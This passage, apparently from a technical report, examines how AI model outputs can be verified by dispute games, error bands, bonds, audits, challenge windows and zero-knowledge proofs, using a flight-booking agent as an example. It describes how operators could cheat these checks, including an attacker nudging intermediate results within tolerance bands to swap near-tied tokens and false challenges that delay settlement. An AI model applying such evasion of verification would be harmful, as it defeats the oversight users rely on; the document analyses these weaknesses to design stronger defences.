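The worst-case band comes from the IEEE standard. One 32-bit addition has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For a sum of n numbers, the error is at most about (n − 1) × u times the total of their absolute values. If 4,096 numbers have absolute values that add up to 1,000, the band is about ±0.24. This band doesn't account for rounding errors going in both directions and partly canceling. If the errors are independent, the total error stays within about 4 × √(n − 1) × u times the same total with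 a probability of at least 99.93%. Yao and colleagues prefer this probabilistic version, which narrows the band to about ±0.015.

To set the measured band, the researchers ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and recorded how far each operation's results differed between every pair of GPUs. For each operation, they calculated percentiles of the differences, such as the median and the 99th, took the largest value seen at each percentile, and tripled it as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bands. The model's owner publishes the measured bands along with the commitment to the weights, so nobody can adjust the bands during a dispute.

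Suppose the operator has posted a result and a challenger's own run falls outside the measured band:

1. The operator divides the model's graph of operations into consecutive slices and posts hashes of what goes into and comes out of each slice.
2. The challenger recomputes the slices and names the first one whose output falls outside the band. This means accepting everything before it, including the small differences.
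3. They repeat this within the named slice until one operation is left.
4. The challenger compares the operator's result for that operation with its own. If any number is outside the worst-case band, the operator has to prove that its result lies within the band, and it loses if it can't.
5. If the result is inside the worst-case band but outside the measured one, a committee re-runs the operation and votes on whether it fits the measured band. The majority decides.

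Unlike the proof in step 4, the vote in step 5 needs an honest majority. The committee members run only one operation, so they need much less computing power than the challenger.

Yao and colleagues tested disputes on four models with between 1,000 and 5,000 operations each. When each step split the model's graph of operations in two, a dispute took 11 steps for BERT-large, an older language model, and 13 for Qwen3-8B. Splitting BERT-large's graph into 12 or more slices cut this to about three steps. A dispute used about 2 million gas on an Ethereum test network, and posting a result without a dispute used about 226,000. To reach the last operation, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model. The amount varies because some halves of the graph contain much more arithmetic than others.

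When nobody objects, TAO adds only 0.3% overhead on Qwen3-8B. This comes from turning on the standard software's deterministic settings, which TAO uses to keep differences small. The figure doesn't include the overhead of 32-bit arithmetic for a provider that normally uses 16 bits.

### How much room the bands leave

To test the bands, Yao and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the model, the input and the bands. The attacker adjusts many intermediate results at once, each within its band, to push the model towards a different output. They divided the possible outputs into five groups by how far they trailed the model's own choice, and picked one target from each group at random. The table shows the highest success rate among the five groups.

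| Model | Measured band | Worst-case band, probabilistic | Worst-case band, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large (text) | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (text) | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

The measured bands produced no disputes against honest runs on 1,000 inputs, and the attacks still failed with bands three times as wide.

The 0% attack success rate is less reassuring for close decisions. A random target is usually a very unlikely token. Judging by the reported averages, Qwen3-8B's targets trailed the top token by about 18 points or more, making them tens of millions of times less likely. An operator who wants the model to pay $372 instead of $289 only has to make the runner-up overtake the top token. Failed attacks under measured bands still narrowed the gap by an average of about 0.8 points with the narrowest bands and about 2 with the widest. Where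 the top token is less than twice as likely as the next, an attacker could probably swap them without leaving the bands. The attacker can't choose where such close decisions occur, but a long agent run will contain some.

Honest GPUs can also choose different tokens when candidates are nearly tied. Yao and colleagues suggest committing in advance to a tie-break rule, such as picking among near-ties with a seed from public data, so that neither party controls the choice. But the rule must define "near", and a token close to that limit could count as tied on one GPU and not on another.

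TAO keeps the speed and the choice of hardware but can't sharply separate honest results from false ones. The bands also go out of date, because a new GPU or driver can round differently enough to put honest results outside them. The owner then has to measure again.

### Random choices and closed models

Even identical computers will write different replies if they draw tokens at random. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, a fixed seed removes this variation, but removing numerical variation requires deterministic kernels whose results don't depend on the batch. Settling a dispute over a sampled reply therefore requires a fixed seed and either such kernels or a tolerance for numerical differences. Suppose the model gives the $372 fare a probability of 0.62, and the software chooses that fare whenever the random number is below the probability. If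 the seed produces 0.6199999, a rounding difference between two GPUs could still change the fare.

The operator has to commit to the seed before the run. Otherwise it could wait for a challenge and then look for a seed that produces the reply it had already sent. EigenAI puts the seed in the request that the customer signs.

The tools need similar treatment, because a challenger who repeats the flight search an hour later may find different fares. The re-run has to use the recorded fare list, so it shows only that the model responded correctly to that list. Alves and colleagues plan to include signed records of outside calls in their receipts.

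RepOps, EigenAI and TAO all require the checker to run the model, so outsiders can't use them when a provider keeps the weights secret. The traveller could send the same conversation to the provider again, but a different reply would prove nothing. Thinking Machines Lab notes that replies from commercial APIs vary even when the model always chooses the most probable token. Yao and colleagues intend TAO for open models, or for regulated settings where authorised checkers get access. If the operator in the flight example rents a closed model, the provider would have to give an authorised checker access before anyone could dispute the model's replies.

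## Who checks the results, and what makes them check?

Every dispute procedure described so far needs someone to re-run the computation and object when the result is wrong. Re-running a language model costs about as much as running it, and a checker who finds no error earns nothing, so checking an honest operator loses money. But if the checker stops, the operator can cheat without being caught. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

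### The verifier's dilemma as a game

Conway and colleagues model the dilemma as a game between one operator and one checker. Running the model costs either of them C. An unchecked false result earns the operator B and costs the checker L, for instance because the checker relies on the same system. If the checker catches a false result, it receives a reward R and the operator loses its stake S.

| | Operator cheats | Operator is honest |
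|---|---|---|
| Checker re-runs the model | Checker R − C, operator −S | Checker −C, operator −C |
| Checker does nothing | Checker −L, operator B | Checker 0, operator −C |

In every cell, either the operator or the checker would do better by switching. If the operator is honest, the checker saves money by doing nothing. The operator then gains by cheating, which makes checking worthwhile again, and checking makes honesty worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, both act at random with particular probabilities.

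If the operator cheats with probability p, checking earns pR − C on average and doing nothing earns −pL. These are equal when p = C/(R + L). If the checker checks with probability v, cheating earns (1 − v)B − vS on average and honesty earns −C. These are equal when v = (B + C)/(B + S).

With C = 1, R = 50, L = 50, B = 20 and S = 100, the operator cheats 1% of the time and the checker checks 17.5% of the time, so about one result in 120 is false and goes unnoticed. The theorem in the opML paper has R + S in the denominator of the checking rate, which would give 14%, but the proof gives B + S. If the checker checked only 14% of the time, cheating would earn the operator 3.2 on average and honesty would cost it 1, so it would always cheat.

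The stake S does not appear in the formula for cheating. If S rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the operator still cheats 1% of the time, but the checker checks only 2.1% of the time, so almost every false result stands. Raising the checker's reward R to 500 reduces cheating to 0.18% of the time. A bigger stake therefore reduces cheating if part of the increase goes to the checker.

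Having several checkers doesn't ensure that anyone checks the results, because each can leave the work to the others. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes this problem in rollups, where the validators responsible for checking have almost nothing to do on the blockchain while all goes well, so nobody can tell a diligent validator from one that is merely online.

### Testing the checkers

opML's remedy is to test the checkers at random and fine those who haven't done the work:

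1. The operator posts a hash of its account address joined to its result, and keeps the result secret for now.
2. Each checker computes the result and hashes it with its own address. If the hash, read as a number, is below a threshold, the checker must respond. A checker who skipped the computation can't tell whether it has to.
3. The operator reveals the result, and anyone can dispute it as usual.
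4. The operator reports checkers who gave a wrong response or none. If the operator's result stands, each of them pays a fine. Half goes to the operator, and the system destroys the rest.

A checker who does nothing now loses, on average, the probability of a test times the fine. If that loss is more than C, the cost of checking, then checking pays even when the operator never cheats. Conway and colleagues prove that in this case the only equilibrium is for the checker to always check and the operator to never cheat.

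The paper's example narrowly misses the condition. A reply of 1,000 tokens costs $0.001 to compute, the test probability is 0.1% and the fine is $1. The expected fine is therefore exactly $0.001, but it has to be more than the cost of computing the reply. A fine of $1.10 would fix this. The overhead matters more, which the paper puts at $0.002 per request, half for interest on the checker's deposit and half for the occasional $1 transaction fee. That is twice the cost of the computation, and it doesn't include the checker's own run.

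Passing the test shows that a checker knows the result, but not that the checker computed it. One checker could do the work and sell the answer to nine others. The operator must also keep the result secret until the checkers have responded, which is awkward when an agent is supposed to act on that result.

In Lee's version for rollups, after the operator posts a Merkle root, the contract sometimes picks one validator at random and requires it to submit the two hashes directly below the root. In the four-record example from the flight run, these are h12 and h34. The contract hashes them together and compares the result with the posted root. A validator that misses the deadline pays a fine, and a mismatch starts a dispute, since either the validator or the operator must be wrong. Lee calculates that fines under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of rounds can keep all validators attentive if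 they have the same costs and attitude to risk. A lazy validator could still pass by getting the two hashes from the operator.

### Paying for random audits

TAO, the system that accepts results within error bands, also pays for some checks in advance. It audits a random share of results and pays the audit committee from users' fees. Volunteers can also challenge any result at their own expense and receive part of the bond if they win. Yao and colleagues use a combined rate of 5% for audits and challenges as an example. At that rate, if the error bands let through one false result in a thousand, the probability of catching a cheat is 4.995%.

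These audits happen even when nobody suspects a problem. But a committee member can vote "clean" without running the model and still collect the fee, so the scheme relies on an honest majority of the committee.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which describes a market where strangers sell computing power for language models, argues that such a market can accept a weaker guarantee than a blockchain can. Every entry in a ledger must be right, but a buyer of many replies only needs each job to be honest "in expectation". The market selects jobs for audit after providers submit their results, so providers can't be honest only on the jobs that will be audited. It also holds back each provider's recent earnings for a while as collateral.

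*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a scheme that draws verifiers at random, rewards those whose results agree and slashes those who disagree. This pays for checking even when nobody cheats, but one honest verifier is no longer enough. By the paper's formula, if honest runs fall outside the tolerance 5% of the time, more than 55% of verifiers must be honest.

### Who receives the bond

A reward only motivates honest challengers if they can expect to receive it. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, analyse a cheating operator that challenges itself from a second account. If the whole bond goes to the first successful challenger and that is the second account, the operator recovers all of it, and the honest challenger receives nothing for the work of finding the error.

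Whose challenge comes first depends on how transactions are ordered. An operator that sells priority itself can outbid everyone, because it pays itself. If an outside party sells priority, the challengers bid until the fee takes nearly all of the reward, which leaves almost nothing to cover the cost of finding the fraud. If the order is random, the reward has to cover the losing challengers' costs too. With ten challengers who each spend $20 finding the error, and a winner who spends another $30 on the dispute, the reward must be at least $230.

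Lee and colleagues propose destroying part of the bond and splitting the rest among all successful challengers. Suppose the system destroys half of an operator's $1,000 bond and ten challengers share the other half, receiving $50 each. If four of them belong to the operator, it recovers $200 and loses $800. Challengers gain nothing by buying priority because every successful challenger gets a share. Each share must cover a challenger's costs, so this example fails if checking costs more than $50. Lee and colleagues also assume that fewer than half of the challengers work for the operator, and they treat a dispute as a single step.

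### How large the fine must be

Yao and colleagues weigh the fine against the money an operator saves by cheating. Suppose an honest reply costs $0.01 to compute and a reply from a smaller model costs $0.001. With a 5% chance of getting caught, any fine above $0.18 makes the substitution unprofitable. If the system also fines honest operators by mistake 1% of the time, the fine must be above $0.225, because being honest no longer avoids it entirely.

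The paper also considers an attacker who alters intermediate results to produce a chosen answer. It concludes that the attack is unprofitable because it costs far more than the fee for the job. But an agent's answer can be worth much more than that fee. An operator could also replace the whole reply and hope nobody checks it.

Suppose a false answer earns the operator G, and the system catches it with probability d and cancels the gain. The operator then gains G with probability 1 − d and loses the fine with probability d. Alves and colleagues state the same condition for EigenAI. Cheating is unprofitable only if the fine exceeds G(1 − d)/d:

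| Chance of catching a false answer | Minimum fine, as a multiple of G |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 17.5% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

If the operator of the flight agent gets a secret $20 commission for choosing the $372 fare, a 5% audit rate requires a fine above $380, which is feasible but more than the ticket costs. For an agent that could divert $1 million, the fine would have to exceed $19 million. If nobody can reverse the transfer, the operator keeps the money even when caught, so the fine must exceed 20 times the gain instead of 19. Held-back earnings offer little protection here, since $50 on hold is only enough to deter a provider from giving a false answer worth about $2.60.

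*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) is more optimistic because it leaves out what an agent gains from a false answer. It compares the expected loss from a false answer (the probability of a challenge times the bond) with the cost of challenging, and concludes that telling the truth is always better. With a $100 bond, a 5% chance of a challenge and a $1 cost to challenge, the expected loss is $5, but a false answer worth $20 would still earn $14 on average.

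An operator can also lose a bond only once. If it cheats on 1,000 open bookings and gains $20 from each one that isn't caught, audits catch about 50 and the other 950 bring in $19,000, far more than a $380 bond. To prevent this, the system would have to re-check all of the operator's open results after finding a false one, or require a bond that grows with the number of open results.

Raising the chance of detection is usually cheaper than raising the fine. At a 95% chance of detection, a fine of about $53,000 is enough to deter cheating for a $1 million gain. For an agent that handles both small and large sums, the sensible policy is to audit a few of the small decisions and nearly all of the large ones.

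Rollups depend on near-certain detection. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the three largest optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025. Deterring the theft of that sum would take a deposit of $570 billion at a 5% detection rate, but only $3 million at 99.99%.

There is little public evidence on who challenges these systems or how often. A lack of disputes wouldn't show that the results are correct, because there would also be none if nobody were checking. Rollup users have a common interest in checking, since a false result can threaten everyone's money and one diligent user protects the rest. By contrast, a flight booking matters mainly to one traveller, who probably can't run the model. In the opML game, an outside checker would lose nothing from a false result (L = 0), and the rate of cheating would double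 from 1% to 2%.

### Access to the data

A checker also needs the model, the full conversation and everything the tools returned. Optimistic rollups publish all their transaction data on the main blockchain so that anyone can construct a fraud proof. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) contrasts them with rollups that use cryptographic proofs, which can publish just the resulting changes. Publishing all of an agent's data could expose the traveller's name, travel dates and card details.

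EigenAI, whose committee re-runs disputed requests inside trusted execution environments, publishes the data in encrypted form:

1. The operator encrypts the request and the output with a public key and posts them to EigenDA, a storage network that can prove an entry is there.
2. No single party holds the private key that decrypts the entries. A group of servers each holds a share, and rebuilding the key takes a minimum number of shares.
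3. When somebody files a challenge, the servers release their shares to a committee member's environment only if its signed statement shows that it is running the approved program.
4. The program rebuilds the key in protected memory, decrypts the entry, and erases the key after the re-run.

Outsiders who see only encrypted text can't tell which results look suspicious, so they have to choose which ones to check at random. EigenAI's "light audits" work this way. A small random group re-runs an entry at low cost, but slashing the operator takes a full challenge. Alves and colleagues suggest paying for light audits with small bounties from usage fees.

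They also list the operator among the parties that never see the unencrypted text. But the operator runs the model on the request before encrypting it, so it must see the text unless it also works inside a trusted execution environment.

The encrypted log adds to what the traveller has to trust. EigenDA must keep every entry available until the challenge window closes, and the number of key holders who collude must stay below the number needed to rebuild the key. The hardware now protects the key as well as the re-run. An attacker who extracted the key from one machine could read every entry encrypted with it, not just the disputed one. EigenAI limits the damage by changing the key periodically. Trusting the committee's verdict also means assuming that honest holders have at least two thirds of the stake. If a dishonest committee approved a false result, the last resort would be for the network's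 depositors to agree on a new version of the ledger that penalises the committee's members, which they are unlikely to do over one flight.

### Proofs need no watcher

Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, note that the soundness of a cryptographic proof doesn't depend on how the participants behave. A traveller who receives a zero-knowledge proof with the reply can check it in seconds, so nobody has to pay a stranger to check it. The prover needs no bond. The prover can also keep the conversation private if the proof system hides its inputs, because nobody has to run the model again.

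The prover pays for this on every run. Auditing one run in twenty with a single re-run adds about 5% to the cost of computing, or 45% with a committee of nine. Proving every reply with Solberg's Sable multiplies computing time by more than 40, which is too much for routine work but can be worthwhile when enough money is at stake. For the agent that could divert $1 million, Sable costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, far less than a $19 million bond. This makes the proof the better choice only if the danger is a false computation, not false data or a bad decision.

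## How long does a dispute take, and what does the delay cost an agent?

Optimistic verification avoids most of the computation that proofs require, but whoever relies on the result has to wait for the challenge window to close, even if nobody objects.

### What a challenge window has to cover

A challenger first has to notice the result and re-run the model. Re-running is quick. Conway and colleagues cite about one second on an A100 for 1,000 tokens from GPT-3.5. Monitoring software can also notice a result quickly, but if it crashes overnight, someone may take hours to restart it.

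The next stage is the dispute game, which takes 20 rounds in the opML dispute described earlier, with one post from each side per round. If each post has a one-hour deadline, two slow parties can stretch the game to 40 hours. Several rollups instead give each side a fixed total time, as on a chess clock. A side's time runs down only when it has to move, and a side that runs out loses, so a party that stalls uses up only its own time.

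The dispute game takes about 70 moves in both Arbitrum's and Optimism's protocols. In a forum discussion of these protocols, one participant estimated that most moves take under five minutes and one takes up to three hours, so the whole game would take less than nine hours if both sides answer promptly.

The rest of the window is a margin in case someone blocks or delays the challenger's messages. L2BEAT, which rates rollups by how decentralised they are, started this discussion with *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*. It says the biggest misconception about challenge windows is that the number of moves determines their length. Conway and colleagues seem to share this misconception when they suggest that fewer rounds could make confirmation almost instant. Fewer rounds shorten the game, but the window still needs the margin against blocked messages.

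### Where the seven days come from

Blocking a challenger's messages can be very profitable on a rollup. If a majority of Ethereum's validators kept the messages out of every block until the dispute window closed, a false result would become final and its author could withdraw other people's money. The same majority couldn't take coins from an ordinary Ethereum account, because moving them requires the owner's signature.

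Everyone else can defend against such a majority by switching to a new version of the ledger that slashes the validators who blocked the messages. L2BEAT's timeline allows 24 hours to detect the blocking, five days to agree on, write and switch to the new version, and one day to play the dispute. Arbitrum's documentation gives the same reason for a seven-day window and credits the proposal to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

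The figure is therefore a guess about how fast a community can react. L2BEAT knows of no detailed plan for the response, and someone replying to its post pointed out that Ethereum's users needed nearly a month to resolve the DAO fork, their best-known emergency change to the ledger. An attacker could also delay messages instead of blocking them. An honest party with a seven-day clock and 35 moves to make runs out of time if each move arrives about five hours late, and the community would also have to recognise this less obvious pattern within a day.

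L2BEAT used to require seven days for Stage 1, the middle level of its ratings. Its *Stage 1 update* lowers this to five but keeps seven for Stage 2, where a rollup has to survive a dishonest majority. The five days allow one day for attacks that bribe block producers and four for network failures.

The one day allowed for bribery is based on how much an attacker could spend. To keep a transaction out of a block, an attacker has to pay the block's producer at least the fee that the transaction offers. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day, so an attacker with $100 billion can spend about $14 million per block for one day. A challenger who offers more than that gets their message in. For network failures, L2BEAT starts from a proposed upper limit of 12 hours, based on Ethereum's worst incidents so far, and multiplies it by eight.

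Windows in use don't always match the round numbers. Arbitrum One, a large rollup, has a window of about 6.4 days, according to Arbitrum. L2BEAT explains that Arbitrum's developers counted the seven days in blocks of about 13 seconds, and Ethereum's blocks later became shorter. Arbitrum's *Customizable challenge period*, a guide for people who launch their own chains, still seems to use the old block time. It lists 30,000 blocks as about 4.5 days, but at 12 seconds per block they take about 4.2.

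These windows all protect billions of dollars, and a flight booking needs much less protection. To keep a challenge that offers a $1 fee out of Ethereum for one hour, an operator would have to bribe 300 block producers with at least $1 each, which isn't worth doing for a $20 commission. Outages are a bigger concern than bribery at this scale, so a window of about a day would probably be enough. If the referee is an arbitrator named in a contract, there are no block producers to bribe, but a procedure that ends in a human vote also needs time for the voters.

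### False challenges

The challenge window is how long a result waits if nobody challenges it. A false challenge can lengthen the wait, even when the result is correct.

Conway and colleagues calculate a worst-case delay for opML. Let T_e be the longest time the computation can take, T_d the longest time one dispute can take, and m the number of verifiers. If m − 1 verifiers are dishonest, they can each open a false dispute against a correct result, one after another. The system then accepts the result after at most T_e + (m − 1) × T_d. The limit is the same for a false result, because the operator's m − 2 accomplices can each stage a dispute before the honest verifier's dispute.

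With 40-hour disputes, the delay can reach 15 days with ten verifiers and 165 days with a hundred. The formula limits the delay only if the number of verifiers is limited. If anyone can join, an attacker can register as many verifiers as it can afford stakes for. Each verifier loses its stake when it loses its dispute, so the stakes have to be large enough that the attacker would lose more money than the delay is worth to it.

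Arbitrum calls this a delay attack, and it replaced its earlier dispute protocol with BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) to stop it. In the earlier protocol, an honest party had to defeat its opponents in separate one-against-one games. In BoLD, the parties dispute claims about the chain's history, regardless of who posted them. All honest parties compute the same history, so they can defend it together against every false version at once.

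Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* puts the longest possible delay under BoLD at about 15 days, however many accounts the attacker has. That includes about 6.4 days to raise disputes, about 6.4 more to resolve them, two days in which Arbitrum's Security Council can intervene, and a little time for computing. BoLD doesn't shorten the normal wait, and an attacker willing to lose a bond can still double it. Arbitrum's *Frequently asked questions about BoLD (FAQ)* gives an example bond of 200 ether, or $600,000 at $3,000 per ether.

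### Can a dispute finish before a proof?

Conway and colleagues argue that opML can reach finality sooner than a proof, because proving a large model can take longer than the challenge window. This was plausible when they wrote, since they cite a proof that took about 80 minutes for a model with one million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a seven-billion-parameter model would have needed more than a year.

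zkLLM proves one pass through a model of that size in 388 seconds. Seven days are 604,800 seconds, about 1,560 times as long, and even the five-day minimum is more than 1,100 times as long. For a single pass, the proof now wins easily against a rollup's window.

Waiting out a short dispute window can take less time than generating a proof. A market for small jobs might close its windows after five minutes, which is less than zkLLM's proving time. Sable would still finish a 4,096-token request in 92.5 seconds, so the window would have to close within a minute and a half to be faster. A challenger could re-run the model in that time, but it could hardly complete a 20-round dispute or recover from a brief network failure.

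Proving a long agent run can also take longer than a seven-day dispute window, depending on how the provider proves it. Proving each token separately with zkLLM would take seven days for about 1,560 tokens. Sable proves whole replies and could cover roughly 27 million tokens in a week on one GPU, if its speed held for longer texts. A coding agent might call its model 500 times with an average of 55,000 tokens of conversation per call, or 27.5 million tokens in total. Proving every call separately with Sable would then take slightly longer than the window.

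A provider can reduce proving time in two ways. It can prove the finished transcript in one pass, as zkAgent does, instead of proving the same conversation 500 times. It can also divide the calls among several GPUs, because the transcript already fixes each call's input, but extra hardware doesn't shorten a challenge window.

### What the waiting costs

Money that waits for finality earns nothing in the meantime. At 5% a year, holding $1 million for seven days costs

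$1,000,000 × 0.05 × 7/365 ≈ $959.

For the $372 flight, the same formula gives 36 cents. The operator's bond must also stay locked for the whole window, in case a challenger wins on the last day. A week's interest on the $380 bond that deterred a $20 commission at a 5% audit rate is also 36 cents. Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so a proof at that price is cheaper than a week-long window whenever the result needs a bond of more than about $67. For the agent that could divert $1 million, a week's interest on a $19 million bond would be more than $18,000.

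These figures apply when each bond covers one result. They exclude the cost of re-running audited results, which makes the window slightly more expensive.

The delay becomes much more serious when one result depends on another. Suppose an agent carries out 20 steps, each using the previous step's result. It can wait for finality after every step, or continue and wait once at the end.

| Arrangement | Total wait | Most steps that one late discovery can undo |
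|---|---|---|
| A seven-day window after each step | 140 days | 1 |
| A window after every five steps | 28 days | 5 |
| One window at the end | 7 days | 20 |

Waiting only at the end is much faster, but an error in the third of 20 steps then invalidates that step and the 17 after it. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong.

Rollups continue without waiting for the dispute window to close. BOB, for example, settles a new result every 12 hours, so with a seven-day window it always has at least 14 results open to dispute, each built on the one before. This works because everything happens inside a ledger, so if a result turns out to be false, the rollup's computers can recompute the later ones from the last correct state. The rollup makes people wait only when they withdraw money to Ethereum, because recomputing can't reverse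 a withdrawal.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent often takes its irreversible step in the middle of a task. Algithami contrasts a request for weather data, which an agent can repeat without harm, with a blockchain transaction, where a mistake can lose the money for good. In the flight run, the agent can repeat its search, but once it has paid $372, the airline has the money.

If the operator waits seven days before paying, the 12:40 fare may be gone. If it pays at once and a challenger proves on the sixth day that the model had selected the $289 ticket, the dispute corrects the record and the operator loses its bond. The traveller still has the wrong ticket. This one is refundable, as the traveller requested, so they can cancel it, but the cheaper seat may have sold out by then. If the fare were non-refundable, the traveller could at best receive compensation.

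The operator can reduce the problem by making only the irreversible steps wait. The search and the model's comparison of fares need no separate challenge window, because a challenger can check them together with the payment request. An agent that only books a flight then waits once. An agent that also books a hotel and sends the itinerary to a client has three irreversible steps, and the airline won't hold the fare while the agent waits.

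Some actions cause harm that a bond cannot compensate for. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends a confidential document to the wrong person, a successful challenge a week later comes too late, so a long challenge window is a poor safeguard against such actions.

### Acting before the window closes

Rollup users who don't want to wait can get their money from an intermediary, which pays out the withdrawal immediately and collects it from the rollup when the window closes. The fee has to cover at least a week's interest, which is $959 per million dollars. An intermediary that re-runs the computation knows whether the result is correct, so its main remaining risk is that someone blocks the challenge to a false result. A card company could do something similar for the traveller by paying the airline today and billing the traveller a week later, unless a challenger has overturned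 the booking by then. Someone still has to bear the loss if the booking was wrong, and the method works only for payments.

An operator can also set aside a bond as large as the possible loss and act at once. If a challenger wins, the traveller gets a refund from the bond. The interest on the bond for the flight is 36 cents. But an agent that moves $1 million a day would have seven $1 million bonds set aside at any moment, costing it about $959 a day in interest.

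Another approach shortens the window when there is evidence that nobody is blocking messages. *Reducing challenge times in rollups* describes a contract that either reports with high confidence that no censorship has occurred or reaches no conclusion. The test counts empty block slots, according to L2BEAT, which credits the idea to Ed Felten. Validators who want to keep a transaction out have to ignore blocks from honest producers who include it, which leaves those producers' slots empty. If 10% of block producers are honest and the others censor them, 688 consecutive slots, a little over two hours, are extremely unlikely to contain 34 or fewer empty ones. But the attacker may know who will produce the next 64 blocks and can wait for a stretch without honest producers. A longer test can allow for this, but L2BEAT reports that the project ended in 2024 because of a different attack.

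#### One proof instead of many rounds

Kailua and OP Succinct Lite resolve rollup disputes without back-and-forth between the parties. The party that claims a result posts the final state and all the intermediate states. A challenger who finds a wrong state publishes a single zero-knowledge proof that the step leading to it was false. Nobody has to prove anything if the result is correct.

RISC Zero, the company behind Kailua, argues that this makes a short window safe. If attackers control less than half of Ethereum, a single message can get through within an hour, even if they exclude it from every block they produce. The company also says that a dishonest majority could defeat any dispute system, however long its window.

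Teixeira and a co-author disagree in a critique on an Ethereum research forum. They argue that the window depends on how long an attacker can block messages, and that blocking one message for a week is enough to steal the money. Both kinds of system therefore need a week if the community allows for a week of blocking, and both can shorten their windows if it allows for only a day. The critique received funding from Cartesi, which develops a rival dispute protocol called Dave.

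Much of the disagreement is about whether the window should allow time to replace a dishonest majority. RISC Zero thinks no window can protect against one, while L2BEAT and the critique count on the community to switch to a new ledger within a week. Against weaker attackers, the time a challenger needs depends on how many messages it must send. L2BEAT calculates that if 99% of block producers exclude a message, it needs about three hours for a 99.99% chance of inclusion. A challenger with 35 moves therefore needs about four and a half days, and one with a single proof needs about three hours. RISC Zero's one-hour window would fail about 5% of the time against an attacker that strong.

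The critique's other objection is that defending against an attack is expensive. BOB uses Kailua and divides each 12-hour result into 3,600 slices of six blocks. An attacker can post 3,600 false claims, each wrong in a different slice, and the defender has to prove every slice. At the critique's estimate of $0.33 per block, a week of such attacks costs the defender about $100,000 before it gets any of the money back. A single machine that needs 3.5 minutes per block would take about a year to prove one week's blocks, according to the critique, though its own figures give two years. To keep running during an attack, a rollup needs as much proving capacity as one that proves every block.

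Dave avoids this by making a large attack far more expensive for the attacker than for the defender. According to the critique, Dave requires only a laptop and a deposit of one ether. Its results still take a week without an attack, and three to five weeks during an attack that costs billions of dollars.

Settling disputes with a single proof may suit AI results better than rollups. Each reply is a separate result, so a challenger needs one proof per false reply, and disproving 10,000 false replies would cost about $640 at Sable's price. But a Sable proof is about 141 MB, far too large for an Ethereum contract, so the referee would have to be an ordinary computer.

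#### Provisional acceptance from trusted hardware

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the model inside a trusted execution environment on an Nvidia H100, so that a client can provisionally accept a reply without waiting for the dispute window to end. The client first checks the signature on a statement from the environment, which also covers hashes of the request and the reply. Anyone can dispute the reply during the window, and the system randomly selects about 1% of results and requires a zero-knowledge proof for them.

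The paper reports about half a second for provisional acceptance and an average of 0.8 seconds with spot checks. Both figures come from simulations. The average looks too low, because the paper also reports that proving a seven-billion-parameter model takes more than 1,200 seconds. Requiring such proofs for 1% of requests would add at least 12 seconds to the average. The paper's prover uses a simplified setup for spot checks, which may explain part of the gap.

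Finality still takes the whole window or a verified proof. If an attacker extracts the hardware's signing key, the attacker's false replies pass the first check, and a challenger can expose them only later. The operator then loses its stake, but an agent that has already bought the ticket relied on the hardware alone. Provisional acceptance is therefore useful for replies that someone can still correct, but for a payment, the buyer has to decide whether to trust the hardware.

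Chan and colleagues suggest proving a larger share of results as their value rises, from none for one-cent questions to all for automated $1,000 trades. Virani (2026), in *AZR*, a proposal for checking AI results on rollups, turns this into a score for each request, R = αV + βA + γD, where V is the money at stake, A is the exposure to attack, D is the sensitivity of the data, and α, β and γ are weights. Requests with low scores get the cheapest check, and those with the highest get a proof. Virani estimates that users would see an answer within five seconds for 80% of requests to a seven-billion-parameter model, but several of the paper's measurements are projections from earlier work. Under optimistic verification, a result becomes final long after the user sees it. An attacker could get a weaker check by making a risky request look harmless, which Virani lists among the attacks to defend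 against.

### Releasing the payment only on proof

A seller of AI answers can avoid the dispute window by proving each answer before it gets paid. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes a working version of this. x402 is a standard that lets software pay for individual web requests. It settles who pays whom, but not whether the seller delivers what it promised. The design adds a contract that holds the money:

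1. The buyer's agent sends a request, and the seller replies with a price, a fingerprint of the model's equations and a commitment to the input.
2. The agent signs a payment authorisation tied to all these details, so nobody can change one of them without invalidating the signature.
3. The seller runs the model and returns the answer in under a second.
4. The seller then proves that this model produced this answer from this input, which takes 2 to 22 seconds depending on the model's size.
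5. A single transaction checks the proof, pays the seller and publishes the answer.
6. If no valid proof arrives before the deadline, the buyer can take the money back without anyone's permission.

In this system the seller bears the delay, which lasts seconds. A buyer who gets a refund keeps the answer, so a seller whose proof arrives late is not paid for the work. On a public test network, opening and settling one payment used about 970,000 gas. A later update put the cost at about 1.8 cents per request. Combining eight proofs and funding many requests from one deposit cut the gas by about 84%. Once the proofs are combined, most of the remaining cost comes from opening each payment rather than checking the proof.

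The main limit is model size. On ordinary hardware, the method works for models with up to a few tens of millions of parameters. That is enough to score transactions or flag suspicious ones, but a language model like Llama-2-7B is hundreds of times larger. The proof also covers only the equations with the published fingerprint, so it doesn't show which model they represent. To show this for one model, the author published its files, and three outside parties rebuilt the same fingerprint from them.

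The payment waits for the proof, but the buyer's agent has the answer within a second and could act on it up to 22 seconds before anyone knows whether the proof will arrive. An agent about to buy a flight should wait for the proof, and the fare will normally last that long.

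## Which claims can each method establish?

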